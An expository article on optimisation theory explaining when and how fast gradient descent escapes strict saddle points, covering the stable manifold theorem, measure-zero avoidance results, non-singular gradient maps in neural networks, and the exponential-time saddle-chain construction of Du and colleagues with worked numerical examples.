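# How gradient descent escapes saddle points, and how the same argument proves lower bounds for learning

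## Gradient descent near a saddle point

Gradient descent is a method for minimising a function by taking repeated small steps in the direction of steepest decrease. Most training in machine learning uses some version of it to reduce a model's error by adjusting the model's parameters. The method stops wherever the slope is zero, and if the function is not convex (roughly, not bowl-shaped), that point may be a saddle point instead of a minimum. A saddle point is like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Since the mid-2010s, theorists have worked out in some detail when gradient descent gets past saddle points and how long that takes. They have since used one of the tools from this work, an estimate of how fast two nearby runs of an unstable process drift apart, to prove limits on what a learner can learn from recorded examples.

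### Stationary points and curvature

Write f for the function to minimise, the *objective*. It takes a vector x of d real numbers and returns a single number. Its gradient ∇f(x), the vector of first derivatives, points in the direction of steepest increase, and gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it at every step:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t)

Here η > 0 is the *step size*. The *Hessian* ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x. It is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of f along its eigenvector, positive if f bends upwards in that direction and negative if it bends downwards.

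Two constants describe how smooth f is. The gradient is ℓ-Lipschitz if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For a twice-differentiable function, this means that the curvature in every direction is at most ℓ in absolute value. The Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz if ‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, which limits how fast the curvature can change. The constant ℓ determines how large a step is safe. If the step size η is at most 1/ℓ, every step lowers f by at least ½η‖∇f(x)‖². The constant ρ determines how far from a point the Hessian at that point is still a good approximation.

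A *stationary point* is a point where the gradient is zero. With η = 1/ℓ, gradient descent reaches a nearly stationary point, where the gradient norm is at most ε, within a number of steps of order ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε². Here x₀ is the start and f* is the lowest value of f. The bound holds because each step before that point lowers f by at least ε²/(2ℓ), and f cannot go below f*. The dimension d does not appear in the bound. But Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* that the standard analysis does not distinguish saddle points from local minima.

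The Hessian usually distinguishes different kinds of stationary points. A *strict saddle* is a stationary point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. This definition also includes local maxima with negative curvature, which is harmless because a minimisation method should avoid those too. It excludes stationary points where the lowest eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the second derivatives there don't determine whether the point is a minimum. The function f(x) = x³ has such a point at zero, and Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, use it to show why theorems about saddle avoidance need the word "strict". One step of gradient descent with step size η takes x to x − 3ηx², so every start in the interval between 0 and 1/(3η) converges to 0, even though f is lower at negative x.

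An algorithm usually stops near a stationary point rather than exactly on one, so the goal needs a tolerance. An *approximate local minimum*, called an *ε-second-order stationary point* in the literature, is a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). A rough calculation explains the square root. Suppose f has curvature −γ along some direction. The Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, so the curvature stays negative for a distance of at least γ/ρ, and over that distance it is guaranteed to produce a slope of order γ²/ρ. If this slope is smaller than ε, it is within the gradient tolerance. The two tolerances match when γ²/ρ = ε, that is, when γ = √(ρε). If all saddles are strict, setting ε to zero leaves exactly the local minima.

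Saddle points matter because in many non-convex problems they are the only points where gradient descent can get stuck without reaching a global minimum. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, work out the simplest case in full. Let M be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues σ₁ > σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0 and unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d. The task is to find the vector x for which xxᵀ best approximates M, by minimising f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖², where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gradient is (xxᵀ − M)x, which vanishes only at the origin and at the points ±√σ_k u_k. At ±√σ_k u_k the curvature is 2σ_k along u_k and σ_k − σ_i along every other u_i. For k = 1 all of these are positive, and the two points are the global minima. For any other k the curvature along u₁ is σ_k − σ₁, which is negative, so the point is a strict saddle,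 meaning a critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The origin, where the Hessian is −M, is also a strict saddle. A run that stops at √σ₂ u₂ has found the second principal component of the data instead of the first. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (2017) extends the result to matrix sensing, matrix completion and robust principal component analysis, which all recover a low-rank matrix from partial or corrupted observations. In these problems every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, so an algorithm that reliably escapes strict saddles solves them.

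*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that deeper models can have non-strict saddles and local minima that are not global when the unknown matrix is a product of three or more factors and the objective penalizes their size. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) study networks whose training starts from very small weights, close to the origin, where the Hessian may have no negative eigenvalue. Training can plateau for a long time before these networks learn anything. The linear analysis below does not apply at saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

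### The gradient map

One step of gradient descent is a function from the current point to the next one, the *gradient map* G(x) = x − η∇f(x). Its fixed points, where G(x) = x, are exactly the stationary points of f. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) starts from this view because it turns a question about optimisation into one about dynamical systems, the mathematics of repeatedly applied maps, which has long covered unstable fixed points.

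Let x* be a fixed point, H the Hessian there, and v a small displacement from it. Then

G(x* + v) = x* + (I − ηH)v + r(v), with ‖r(v)‖ ≤ ½ηρ‖v‖²

The matrix I − ηH is the *Jacobian* of the map, its matrix of first derivatives. It has the same eigenvectors as H, and each eigenvalue λ of H becomes 1 − ηλ. If η < 1/ℓ, each step multiplies a displacement along a direction of positive curvature by a number between 0 and 1, so the displacement shrinks. Along a direction of negative curvature −γ, the multiplier is 1 + ηγ, which is greater than 1, so the displacement grows. Along a direction of zero curvature, the multiplier is exactly 1, and how the displacement changes depends on the small remainder r(v).

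Dynamical systems theory calls a fixed point *unstable* if the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value. Every strict saddle is therefore an unstable fixed point of gradient descent, whatever the step size, as Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) note in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*. (The converse fails if the steps are too large. When ηλ exceeds 2, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is below −1, and gradient descent overshoots further each time even at a perfectly good minimum.)

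The eigenvectors with multipliers below 1 span the *stable subspace* at x*, and those with multipliers above 1 span the *unstable subspace*. Any eigenvectors with zero curvature have multiplier 1 and span a neutral subspace. If f is exactly quadratic, the remainder is zero, and each step multiplies the displacement's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's multiplier, independently of the other components.

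### Whether the iteration escapes, and how fast

The function f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² has a saddle at the origin. With step size η = 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. If y starts at 0, it stays there and gradient descent converges to the saddle. From any other starting point, gradient descent eventually moves away, but this can take many steps if y starts close to 0. From y = 10⁻¹⁰, y takes 242 steps to reach 1, because ln(10¹⁰)/ln(1.1) ≈ 241.6. It takes 49 steps from 10⁻² and 484 from 10⁻²⁰. Starting ten times closer to 0 adds about 24 steps.

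For this function, the gradient norm equals the distance from the origin. On the run from (1, 10⁻¹⁰), it starts at 1, falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁶ around step 115, when the shrinking x and the growing y are about equal, and then rises again. A program that stops once the gradient norm is below 10⁻⁵ would stop at step 110 and correctly report a stationary point. But the test for an approximate local minimum would reject this point, because the Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −1.

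So whether gradient descent escapes and how fast it escapes are separate questions. In the example, it fails to escape only if it starts on the line y = 0, and a start drawn at random from a square around the origin has probability zero of landing there. The escape time depends on the initial distance from that line, |y₀|, and the strength of the negative curvature, γ. In general, growth from |y₀| to 1 takes ln(1/|y₀|)/ln(1 + ηγ) steps, or roughly ln(1/|y₀|)/(ηγ) when ηγ is small. The initial distance enters only through a logarithm, so it slows the escape little unless it is extremely small. Weak curvature slows it more, because the time grows in proportion to 1/γ. In the matrix problem above, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.99, the negative curvature at √σ₂ u₂ is only −0.01, and the same ten-billion-fold growth takes about 23,000 steps instead of 242.

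We cannot always rule out such flat saddles in advance. *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) shows that for factorisation into two separate factors, every saddle is strict, but its negative eigenvalue can be arbitrarily close to zero. The paper also shows that some starting points confine gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, to a set on which the negative curvature at the saddles stays bounded away from zero.

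Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point, but their theorem does not bound the number of steps needed to escape one. Jin and colleagues give this as a reason for their own work, in which small random displacements keep the iteration from staying too close to the points from which gradient descent converges to a saddle.

### Stable and unstable manifolds

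For most functions the bad set is not a flat subspace. Add a term to the example, so that f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² + x²y. The Hessian at the origin is the same as before, and so are the stable and unstable subspaces, the x axis and the y axis. The gradient map is now

x ↦ (1 − η)x − 2ηxy,  y ↦ (1 + η)y − ηx²

Gradient descent started at (0.1, 0) does not converge to the saddle, even though this point lies exactly on the stable subspace. The first step moves y to −0.001, and the multiplier of 1.1 then increases its magnitude until y reaches −1 after about 60 steps. The starting points near the origin that do converge lie on a curve close to the parabola y = x²/(3 − η). This curve touches the x axis at the saddle and bends away from the axis on either side.

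This curve is the *stable manifold*, the curved counterpart of the stable subspace. The *unstable manifold* is a surface through the fixed point, tangent to the unstable subspace, along which the iteration carries nearby points away. Points on it converge to the saddle when the map runs backwards. In this example, the unstable manifold is the y axis, which the extra term leaves straight. The *stable set* of a fixed point consists of all starting points from which the iteration converges to it, including distant ones that take many steps to get near it.

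The optimisation papers cite the centre-stable version of the stable manifold theorem, which also allows multipliers equal to 1. The theorem shows that every point whose iterates stay near the fixed point for ever lies on a surface whose dimension is the number of multipliers that are at most 1. A strict saddle has at least one multiplier above 1, so the surface has at least one dimension fewer than the whole space and has zero volume. Almost no starting point near the saddle can therefore converge to it. However, the theorem gives no rate of escape, and a starting point just off the surface can stay near the saddle for arbitrarily long.

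*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses an escape argument from Jin and colleagues to prove lower bounds for learning, and describes it as "a quantitative analogue of the classical unstable manifold theorem". The optimisation papers refer instead to the stable manifold theorem, but both names refer to the same splitting of directions at a fixed point. The stable manifold theorem locates the points that fail to leave the area around the fixed point. The escape argument tracks how a displacement grows in an expanding direction and bounds the time until a trajectory has to leave.

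This does not require locating the stable manifold. In the first example, suppose any two starts have y coordinates that differ by 10⁻¹⁰. The gap between these coordinates also grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so after 242 steps it exceeds 1, and at least one of the runs is more than ½ away from the line y = 0. The same reasoning works for a general f as long as both runs stay close enough to the saddle for the Hessian there to approximate the Hessian along their paths. How close they must stay depends on ρ.

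The map need not come from gradient descent, but gradient descent is an especially easy case because its Jacobian is symmetric. The growing and shrinking directions are therefore perpendicular, and to first order, motion along one does not affect motion along the other. The Jacobian for a robot's motion under a learned controller is generally not symmetric, so Simchowitz and colleagues had to extend the estimate to Jacobians in which the two kinds of direction interact.

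## Why almost every start avoids saddle points

Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. They assumed that f is twice continuously differentiable with an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, and that the step size η is a constant below 1/ℓ. The start has to come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that sets of zero volume have zero probability. The proof takes a classical theorem about the neighbourhood of a fixed point and extends its conclusion to distant starts.

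### The centre-stable manifold theorem

The theorem, outlined in the previous section, confines any run that stays near an unstable fixed point for ever to a thin surface. To state it precisely, let x* be a fixed point of a smooth map G that has a smooth inverse near x*. Let E_cs, the *centre-stable subspace*, be the span of the eigenvectors of the Jacobian at x* whose multipliers are at most 1 in absolute value, and let E_u be the span of the others. (For gradient descent the Jacobian is symmetric, so these two subspaces together span the whole space.) Then there is a ball B around x* and a smooth surface W through x*, tangent to E_cs and of the same dimension, such that:

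- if x is on W and G(x) is in B, then G(x) is on W;
- if x and all its later iterates G(x), G(G(x)), … are in B, then x is on W.

The proof of saddle avoidance uses only the second property. The converse of that property can fail, because a point on W may leave B along a direction of zero curvature.

Muşat and Boumal (2026) give a readable account of the standard proof in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*. Any point near x* can be written as x* + y + z, with y in E_cs and z in E_u. The proof constructs a function φ from E_cs to E_u such that G maps its graph, the set of points with z = φ(y), into itself. It starts with φ = 0, whose graph is the flat subspace, and repeatedly replaces the current function with the one whose graph G maps into the current graph. Suppose G stretches vectors in E_u by at least μ and vectors in E_cs by at most λ, where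 1 ≤ λ < μ, up to a nonlinear remainder with Lipschitz constant ε. Each replacement then multiplies the distance between two candidate functions by at most (λ + ε)/(μ − 2ε). In a small enough ball, ε is small enough to make this factor less than 1, so the candidates converge to a single φ.

In the earlier example f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² + x²y with η = 0.1, the successive candidates are y = 0, then roughly y = 0.091x², 0.158x² and 0.207x². They approach the curve y = x²/2.9 ≈ 0.345x².

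Let V = ‖z − φ(y)‖ measure how far a point is from the finished graph. Each step multiplies V by at least μ − 2ε, which is greater than 1. If V is positive at the start, it grows exponentially and the run must leave the ball. So a run that never leaves must have V = 0, which puts it on the graph.

### From the neighbourhood of a saddle to the whole space

Suppose gradient descent from x₀ converges to a strict saddle x*. From some step T onwards, all iterates stay in B, so x_T is on W. Because the saddle is strict, W has at most d − 1 dimensions, so it has *measure zero*, meaning that boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it.

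This restricts x_T, but we chose x₀ at random, and x₀ may be thousands of steps earlier. All we know about x₀ is that T steps of gradient descent take it onto W. If the gradient map could flatten a solid region onto a thin surface, the set of such starts could have positive volume.

The condition η < 1/ℓ rules this out. If G(x) = G(y), then x − y = η(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), so ‖x − y‖ ≤ ηℓ‖x − y‖. Since ηℓ < 1, x must equal y, so no two points have the same image. Every point y is also the image of some x, namely the minimiser of ½‖x − y‖² − ηf(x). This function has curvature of at least 1 − ηℓ > 0 in every direction, so it has exactly one minimiser. Its gradient is zero there, which gives y = x − η∇f(x) = G(x).

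So G has an inverse. The same calculation gives ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≥ (1 − ηℓ)‖x − y‖, so one step backwards stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ηℓ). Boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover W, and their total volume is still arbitrarily small after this stretch. The set of points that one step takes into W therefore has measure zero, and repeating the argument shows the same for T steps. We don't know T, but it is a whole number, so the union of these sets over all possible T is countable and also has measure zero. This proves the theorem for one saddle.

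*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives an example in which gradient descent can reach a strict saddle from a whole interval of starts if the step is too long. Let f(θ) = ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2 and f(θ) = θ² elsewhere. The origin is a local maximum with curvature −6, so it counts as a strict saddle. With η = 0.5, a step from any θ with |θ| > 2 goes to θ − 0.5 · 2θ = 0, so all of these starts reach the local maximum in one step and stay there. With η = 0.25, a step from the same θ only halves it, and the map no longer sends a whole interval to a point.

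### Saddles that are not isolated

The 2016 result covers one saddle at a time, so it extends to any countable number of them, which includes every case where the saddles are isolated. But saddles often form curves or surfaces, usually because f has a symmetry. In the matrix problem of the previous section, suppose we replace the vector x with a matrix X of several columns. Rotating X does not change XXᵀ, so every saddle except the origin belongs to a continuum of saddles. Each of them has a stable set of measure zero, but uncountably many such sets can add up to something large. (A square, after all, is the union of its points.)

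Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, extended the theorem to this case. Their 2017 paper with Lee and colleagues uses the same argument. The balls B around the saddles cover the set of saddles, and any cover of a subset of ℝᵈ by open balls contains a countable one. So we can choose countably many balls B₁, B₂, …, with surfaces W₁, W₂, …, that still cover every saddle. A run that converges to a saddle eventually stays inside one of these balls, B_i, and is then on W_i. Every bad start therefore reaches one of countably many surfaces after some number of steps, and the set of such starts has measure zero.

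This argument needs the centre-stable version of the theorem because saddles can form a curve. Along that curve the curvature is zero, so the multiplier is exactly 1. A run can stay forever in the ball around one saddle while converging to a neighbouring one, and W must contain that run too.

### Doing without a global Lipschitz gradient

Many ordinary functions have unbounded curvature, including the one Lee and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem, f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². It has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, ±1). Its curvature along y is 3y² − 1, which no finite ℓ bounds over the whole plane. Panageas and Piliouras proved that the theorem still holds if the gradient is Lipschitz only on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. For this function, the strip |y| < 2 works for any η below 1/11, because the curvature there is less than 11 and every step from inside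 the strip ends inside it.

Within the strip, only starts on the x axis converge to the saddle. Outside the strip, some other starts do too. With η = 0.05, for example, a step takes y to y(1.05 − 0.05y²), so a start with y = √21 ≈ 4.58 lands exactly on the x axis. Although G is not invertible on the whole plane, these extra starts form lines, which have no area.

So the theorem holds even if G has no full inverse, as long as the set of points that G sends into any set of measure zero also has measure zero. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar call such a map *non-singular*. A continuously differentiable map is non-singular exactly when its Jacobian is invertible at almost every point.

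For a twice continuously differentiable f, the gradient map is non-singular for almost every step size, however large. For a fixed x, the matrix I − η∇²f(x) fails to be invertible only when η is the reciprocal of a positive eigenvalue of the Hessian, which happens for at most d values of η. The pairs (x, η) where invertibility fails therefore have measure zero, so for almost every η the points x where it fails have measure zero too. The step size η = 0.5 in the example above is an exception because the curvature equals 2 on a whole region, and the problem disappears at η = 0.49.

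### Other algorithms and changing step sizes

Lee and colleagues (2017) show that for any map whose Jacobian is invertible everywhere, the starting points that converge to an unstable fixed point have measure zero. To apply this to an algorithm, we need to check that its Jacobian is invertible and that strict saddles are unstable fixed points. For the proximal point method, which moves from x to the minimiser of f(z) + ‖x − z‖²/(2η), the multiplier along a direction of curvature −γ is 1/(1 − ηγ). This is again greater than 1, so strict saddles are unstable. The paper also covers coordinate descent, which updates one coordinate or block of coordinates at a time; mirror descent, which replaces the usual squared distance with a measure of distance suited to the problem; and gradient descent on curved surfaces such as spheres. None of these methods needs second derivatives, or any randomness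 after the starting point is chosen.

If the algorithm picks at random which coordinate to update, the map changes from step to step. In *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*, Chen, Li and Li (2025) replaced the multipliers with long-run average growth rates and proved that the combinations of start and coordinate sequence that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero. Their theorem still requires a bounded Hessian. It also requires every Hessian eigenvalue at a strict saddle to be non-zero, which excludes curves of saddles.

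The classical theorem does not apply to step sizes that shrink towards zero, because the multiplier 1 + η_kγ then tends to 1 and no fixed growth factor greater than 1 holds at every step. Whether a run escapes depends on the sum of the step sizes. On f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y², steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … multiply y by (n + 2)/2 after n steps, which grows without limit. Starting from y = 10⁻¹⁰, y takes about twenty billion steps to reach 1, compared with 242 at a constant step of 0.1. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, whose sum is finite, y never grows by more than a factor of about 1.84 and x falls only to half its starting value, so the run converges to a point that isn't stationary.

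*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points: The Case of Vanishing Step-sizes* (Panageas, Piliouras and Wang, 2019) proves a stable manifold theorem for step sizes that shrink no faster than 1/k. The paper states the theorem for both isolated and non-isolated saddles, but Muşat and Boumal report that the proof does not cover non-isolated saddles, and that Panageas, Piliouras and Wang confirmed this to them.

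Muşat and Boumal's own theorem covers step sizes that change during the run, and it doesn't require a Lipschitz gradient. They replace the single graph that G maps into itself with a sequence of graphs, one for each step, and each step's map sends its graph into the next. A run that stays near the saddle must be on the matching graph at every step, and each graph has measure zero. For gradient descent, the result applies to any twice continuously differentiable f and almost every initial step size η₀. The step size can stay constant, shrink like η₀/(k + 1)^p with 0 < p ≤ 1, or follow such a decay multiplied by a cosine wave.

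The maps in the sequence need to have the same centre-stable and unstable subspaces. Muşat and Boumal give two linear maps of the plane that are each unstable at the origin, yet send every point there after six steps when applied in a suitable order. Each map has a growing direction, but the other map turns it into a direction that is sent to zero. Gradient descent cannot do this at a saddle because I − η_kH has the same eigenvectors for every step size.

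### Avoiding saddles without reaching a minimum

These results also cover step sizes so large that gradient descent avoids the minima. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) shows this for f(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)². Every point with xy = 1 is a global minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and x² + y². When η(x² + y²) is greater than 2, the multiplier 1 − η(x² + y²) is below −1, so the minimum is an unstable fixed point and almost every run avoids it, just as it avoids a saddle. With η = 0.4, minima with x² + y² up to 5 can still attract runs. But x² + y² is at least 2 wherever xy = 1, so for η above 1 every minimum is unstable and gradient descent converges from almost no start. The paper proves that a threshold of this kind exists for all linear networks (neural networks without non-linear activations) trained with squared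 error.

Even with η < 1/ℓ, a random start does not guarantee a minimum. The function falls at every step, but Panageas and Piliouras point out that this only brings the iterates closer to the set of stationary points, and they need not settle on one of them. The theorem also does not rule out a run that goes to infinity. Lee and colleagues therefore add conditions that ensure a limit exists, for example that the stationary points are isolated and f is large outside bounded regions, or that f is analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series) and the iterates stay bounded. If every saddle is also strict, the limit is a local minimum with probability one.

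### Neural networks

The original assumptions almost never hold for neural networks. The gradient of the loss is usually not Lipschitz in the network's parameters. Many networks also use the ReLU activation max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, so the loss may have no Hessian at some of its saddles.

In *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022) dealt with both problems for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, trained to fit a straight line on an interval. They proved a version of the centre-stable theorem in which the Jacobian at the saddle need not be invertible, though the resulting surface may have corners. For saddles without a Hessian, they altered the gradient formula for the neurons responsible, which does not change the end of any run that converges to that saddle. They concluded that, for almost every step size, most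 of the saddles attract only a measure-zero set of starts.

Their theorem leaves out saddles where some hidden neuron has zero input weight and zero bias, and some of the saddles where no neuron contributes to the output. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of bad outcomes. If every hidden neuron outputs zero on the whole interval at the start, the neurons' parameters have zero gradient and never change, so gradient descent can only adjust the constant term. Such starts have positive volume, and with small steps they lead to a local minimum where the network outputs a constant. Cheridito and colleagues give a test that can rule out a bad outcome. Let the line have slope s, the interval length L, and the network an even number N of hidden neurons. For almost every step size and almost every start from which gradient descent converges, a final loss below s²L³/(12(N − 1)⁴) implies that the final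 loss is zero.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) cover far more realistic networks but prove only part of what saddle avoidance needs. They show that for almost every step size, the gradient map is non-singular for networks built from fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, with any training data and any piecewise analytic activations, including ReLU. Composing two functions that are analytic almost everywhere can produce one that is not, because the inner function may output only values from the exceptional set where the outer function is not analytic. They use the layered structure of the network to rule this out. The proof does not extend to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step, because forcing weights to be equal might confine the parameters to the exceptional set. They conjecture that the result holds there too.

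Non-singularity handles the backward steps from W to the start, but obtaining W also requires the gradient map to be close to linear near each saddle and the saddles to be strict. The first condition can fail at a kink, and some deep networks have saddles that are not strict.

### Flat saddles and the missing time bound

At a saddle whose lowest curvature is exactly zero, the higher-order terms determine whether almost every start avoids it. Adding ½y² to the earlier example x³ gives such a saddle, and for η < 1 it attracts a region of infinite area. The function x³ − 3xy² also has a saddle at the origin, where its Hessian is zero, but gradient flow converges to it only along three rays, which have zero area. In general, no simple test on derivatives can distinguish the saddles that almost every start avoids from the others, since deciding whether a stationary point is a local minimum is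 NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four.

For strict saddles, the theorem doesn't bound how long escape takes. Slow escapes are rare on the quadratic ½x² − ½y² with η = 0.1, where only about one in 14,000 of all starts with |y| ≤ 1 still has |y| ≤ 1 after 100 steps. The general proof gives no such estimate. Runs that enter a thin layer around W also stay near the saddle for a long time, and this layer has positive volume. Each backward step can multiply volume by up to (1 − ηℓ)^(−d), which is 2¹⁰⁰ for η = 1/(2ℓ) in 100 dimensions. A set of volume zero still has volume zero after these steps, but a very thin layer near the saddle can expand into a large region of starts. On functions where gradient descent passes many saddles in a row, the total time can grow exponentially with the dimension, even from an ordinary random start.

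## How plain gradient descent can take exponential time

Gradient descent waits very long at a single saddle only if its start is extremely unlucky. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, give two examples, both of which they consider unnatural. In one, the run starts in an extremely thin band around the saddle's stable set. In the other, it starts extremely far away, on a long slope that squeezes ordinary starts into such a band. For their main result, which needs neither kind of start, they built a smooth function on which gradient descent, started at random in a cube, passes d saddles in turn and takes longer and longer to leave them.

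### Why the waits grow

Two saddles are enough to show the mechanism. Near the first, at the origin, let

f(x₁, x₂) = −½γx₁² + ½Lx₂²

The run leaves along x₁. Once x₁ reaches 1, the function changes to one with a saddle at (2, 0), where x₂ is the direction of escape:

f(x₁, x₂) = ½L(x₁ − 2)² − ½γx₂²

(Du and colleagues leave out the factors of ½, which doubles both curvatures but doesn't change their ratio.)

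At the first saddle, each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + ηγ and x₂ by 1 − ηL. So while the run waits for x₁ to grow, x₂ shrinks towards zero, and x₂ is the coordinate that has to grow at the second saddle. Let T₁ and T₂ be the steps at which the run leaves the first and second saddle, counted from the start. To leave the second saddle, x₂ has to reach 1:

(1 + ηγ)^(T₂ − T₁) · (1 − ηL)^(T₁) · x₂(0) ≥ 1

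Now take logarithms. Since ln(1 + ηγ) ≤ ηγ, ln(1 − ηL) ≤ −ηL and x₂(0) ≤ 1, this gives

T₂ − T₁ ≥ (L/γ)T₁, and therefore T₂ ≥ (1 + L/γ)T₁

In the chain of d saddles, coordinate k is the direction of escape at saddle k, and each later coordinate has curvature L until the iterate reaches the corresponding saddle. When the iterate leaves saddle k, coordinate k + 1 has therefore been shrinking for all T_k steps. The same calculation gives T_{k+1} ≥ (1 + L/γ)T_k, and so T_d ≥ (1 + L/γ)^(d−1) T₁.

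Suppose L = γ and the run spends ten steps at the first saddle. The total number of steps then at least doubles with each further saddle, so after twenty saddles it is at least 10 · 2¹⁹, or about 5.2 million. This bound is nearly exact when the step size η is small. With ηγ = ηL = 0.1, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, the total grows by a factor of 2.105 per saddle, and twenty saddles take about 14 million steps. The smallest positive double-precision number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and the eleventh coordinate would shrink below that before the run reached the eleventh saddle.

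The paper's full proof has the same factor, written (L + γ)/γ. In its informal sketch, the paper describes this factor as the ratio between the numbers of steps needed to escape successive saddles, but the times in the sketch's formula count from the start of the run. So the time spent at the second saddle alone may be only L/γ times the time spent at the first.

### The theorem

Suppose the start is uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. Du and colleagues prove that there is a function f on the whole of ℝᵈ, with |f| and the constants ℓ and ρ all at most polynomial in d, such that:

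- with probability one, gradient descent with any step size η ≤ 1/ℓ stays at least a constant distance away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d;
- with probability at least 1 − e^(−d), perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small, comes within ε of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

The polynomial limits on the constants matter because slow progress would be unsurprising on a function that was exponentially steep or sharply bending. Plain gradient descent also takes exponentially many steps to reach even an approximate local minimum, for some tolerance ε that shrinks only polynomially with d. This is consistent with the theorem that almost every start avoids strict saddles, because plain gradient descent still reaches a minimum of this function with probability one, though it takes exponentially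 many steps.

The result extends to other starting distributions, such as Gaussians. If a distribution puts probability at least 1 − δ on some cube, we can shift and stretch f to fit that cube, and the conclusion holds with at least that probability.

### Joining the pieces

The two-saddle function above jumps where its pieces meet, so the proof needs a smoother version. Du and colleagues widen each piece and put a buffer between neighbours. For a constant τ, the saddles are at (0, …, 0), (4τ, 0, …, 0) and so on up to (4τ, …, 4τ, 0), and the minimum is at (4τ, …, 4τ). Coordinate k starts between 0 and τ, crosses the buffer from τ to 2τ after the earlier coordinates have crossed theirs, and then settles into a bowl centred at 4τ.

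In the buffer, f depends on the departing coordinate x_k and the next coordinate x_{k+1} through g₁(x_k) + g₂(x_k)x²_{k+1}, where g₁ and g₂ are polynomials. As x_k increases, g₂ falls from ½L to −½γ, which turns a valley along x_{k+1} into a ridge. g₁ keeps the slope along x_k at least as steep as it was on entry, so the buffer contains no stationary point and gradient descent crosses it in at most 1/(ηγ) steps. The polynomials match the value, gradient and Hessian of the neighbouring pieces at both ends. x_{k+1} may start to grow inside the buffer, but by at most a factor of 1 + ηγ per step, and the recursion still holds once we subtract the crossing times.

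So far the function is defined only on a tube of boxes, with the saddles on its boundary. Reflecting the tube in every coordinate gives 2^d copies that together contain the whole starting cube. It also puts the saddles in the interior and creates 2^d minima. Finally, Whitney's extension theorem for smooth functions on closed sets extends f to all of ℝᵈ. The extension may add stationary points outside the original region, but gradient descent never leaves that region.

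The proof sets L = e, γ = 1 and τ = e, so the total number of steps grows by a factor of at least e + 1 ≈ 3.7 per saddle. In 20 dimensions, this means more than 68 billion steps. The machine-learning conference NIPS published its reviews of *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) alongside the paper. One referee lists several miscalculations in the submitted proof, mostly in the joining polynomials, but doesn't think they threaten its correctness.

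### Experiments

Du and colleagues ran plain and perturbed gradient descent on this function in 5 and 10 dimensions, with γ = 1 and L equal to 1, 1.5, 2 or 3. The step size was half the inverse of the largest curvature in the quadratic pieces. The perturbations had size at most e/100, which is small compared with the boxes but far larger than a coordinate that has been shrinking for hundreds of steps.

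The plots show f falling in stages, with a flat stretch for each saddle. For plain gradient descent, each flat stretch is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, which increases with L. For perturbed gradient descent, the flat stretches all have about the same length, of order 1/(ηγ). Perturbed gradient descent was faster in all eight settings.

The plots stop at 1,000 iterations for d = 5 and 2,000 for d = 10. The recursion gives a minimum time for plain gradient descent to leave the last saddle, namely (2L/γ)(1 + L/γ)^(d−1) steps at this step size:

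| L (γ = 1) | Growth factor per saddle | Minimum steps, d = 5 | Minimum steps, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 117 | about 11,400 |
| 2 | 3 | 324 | about 78,700 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,536 | about 1.6 million |

In four of the eight settings, then, plain gradient descent could not have finished within the plotted range.

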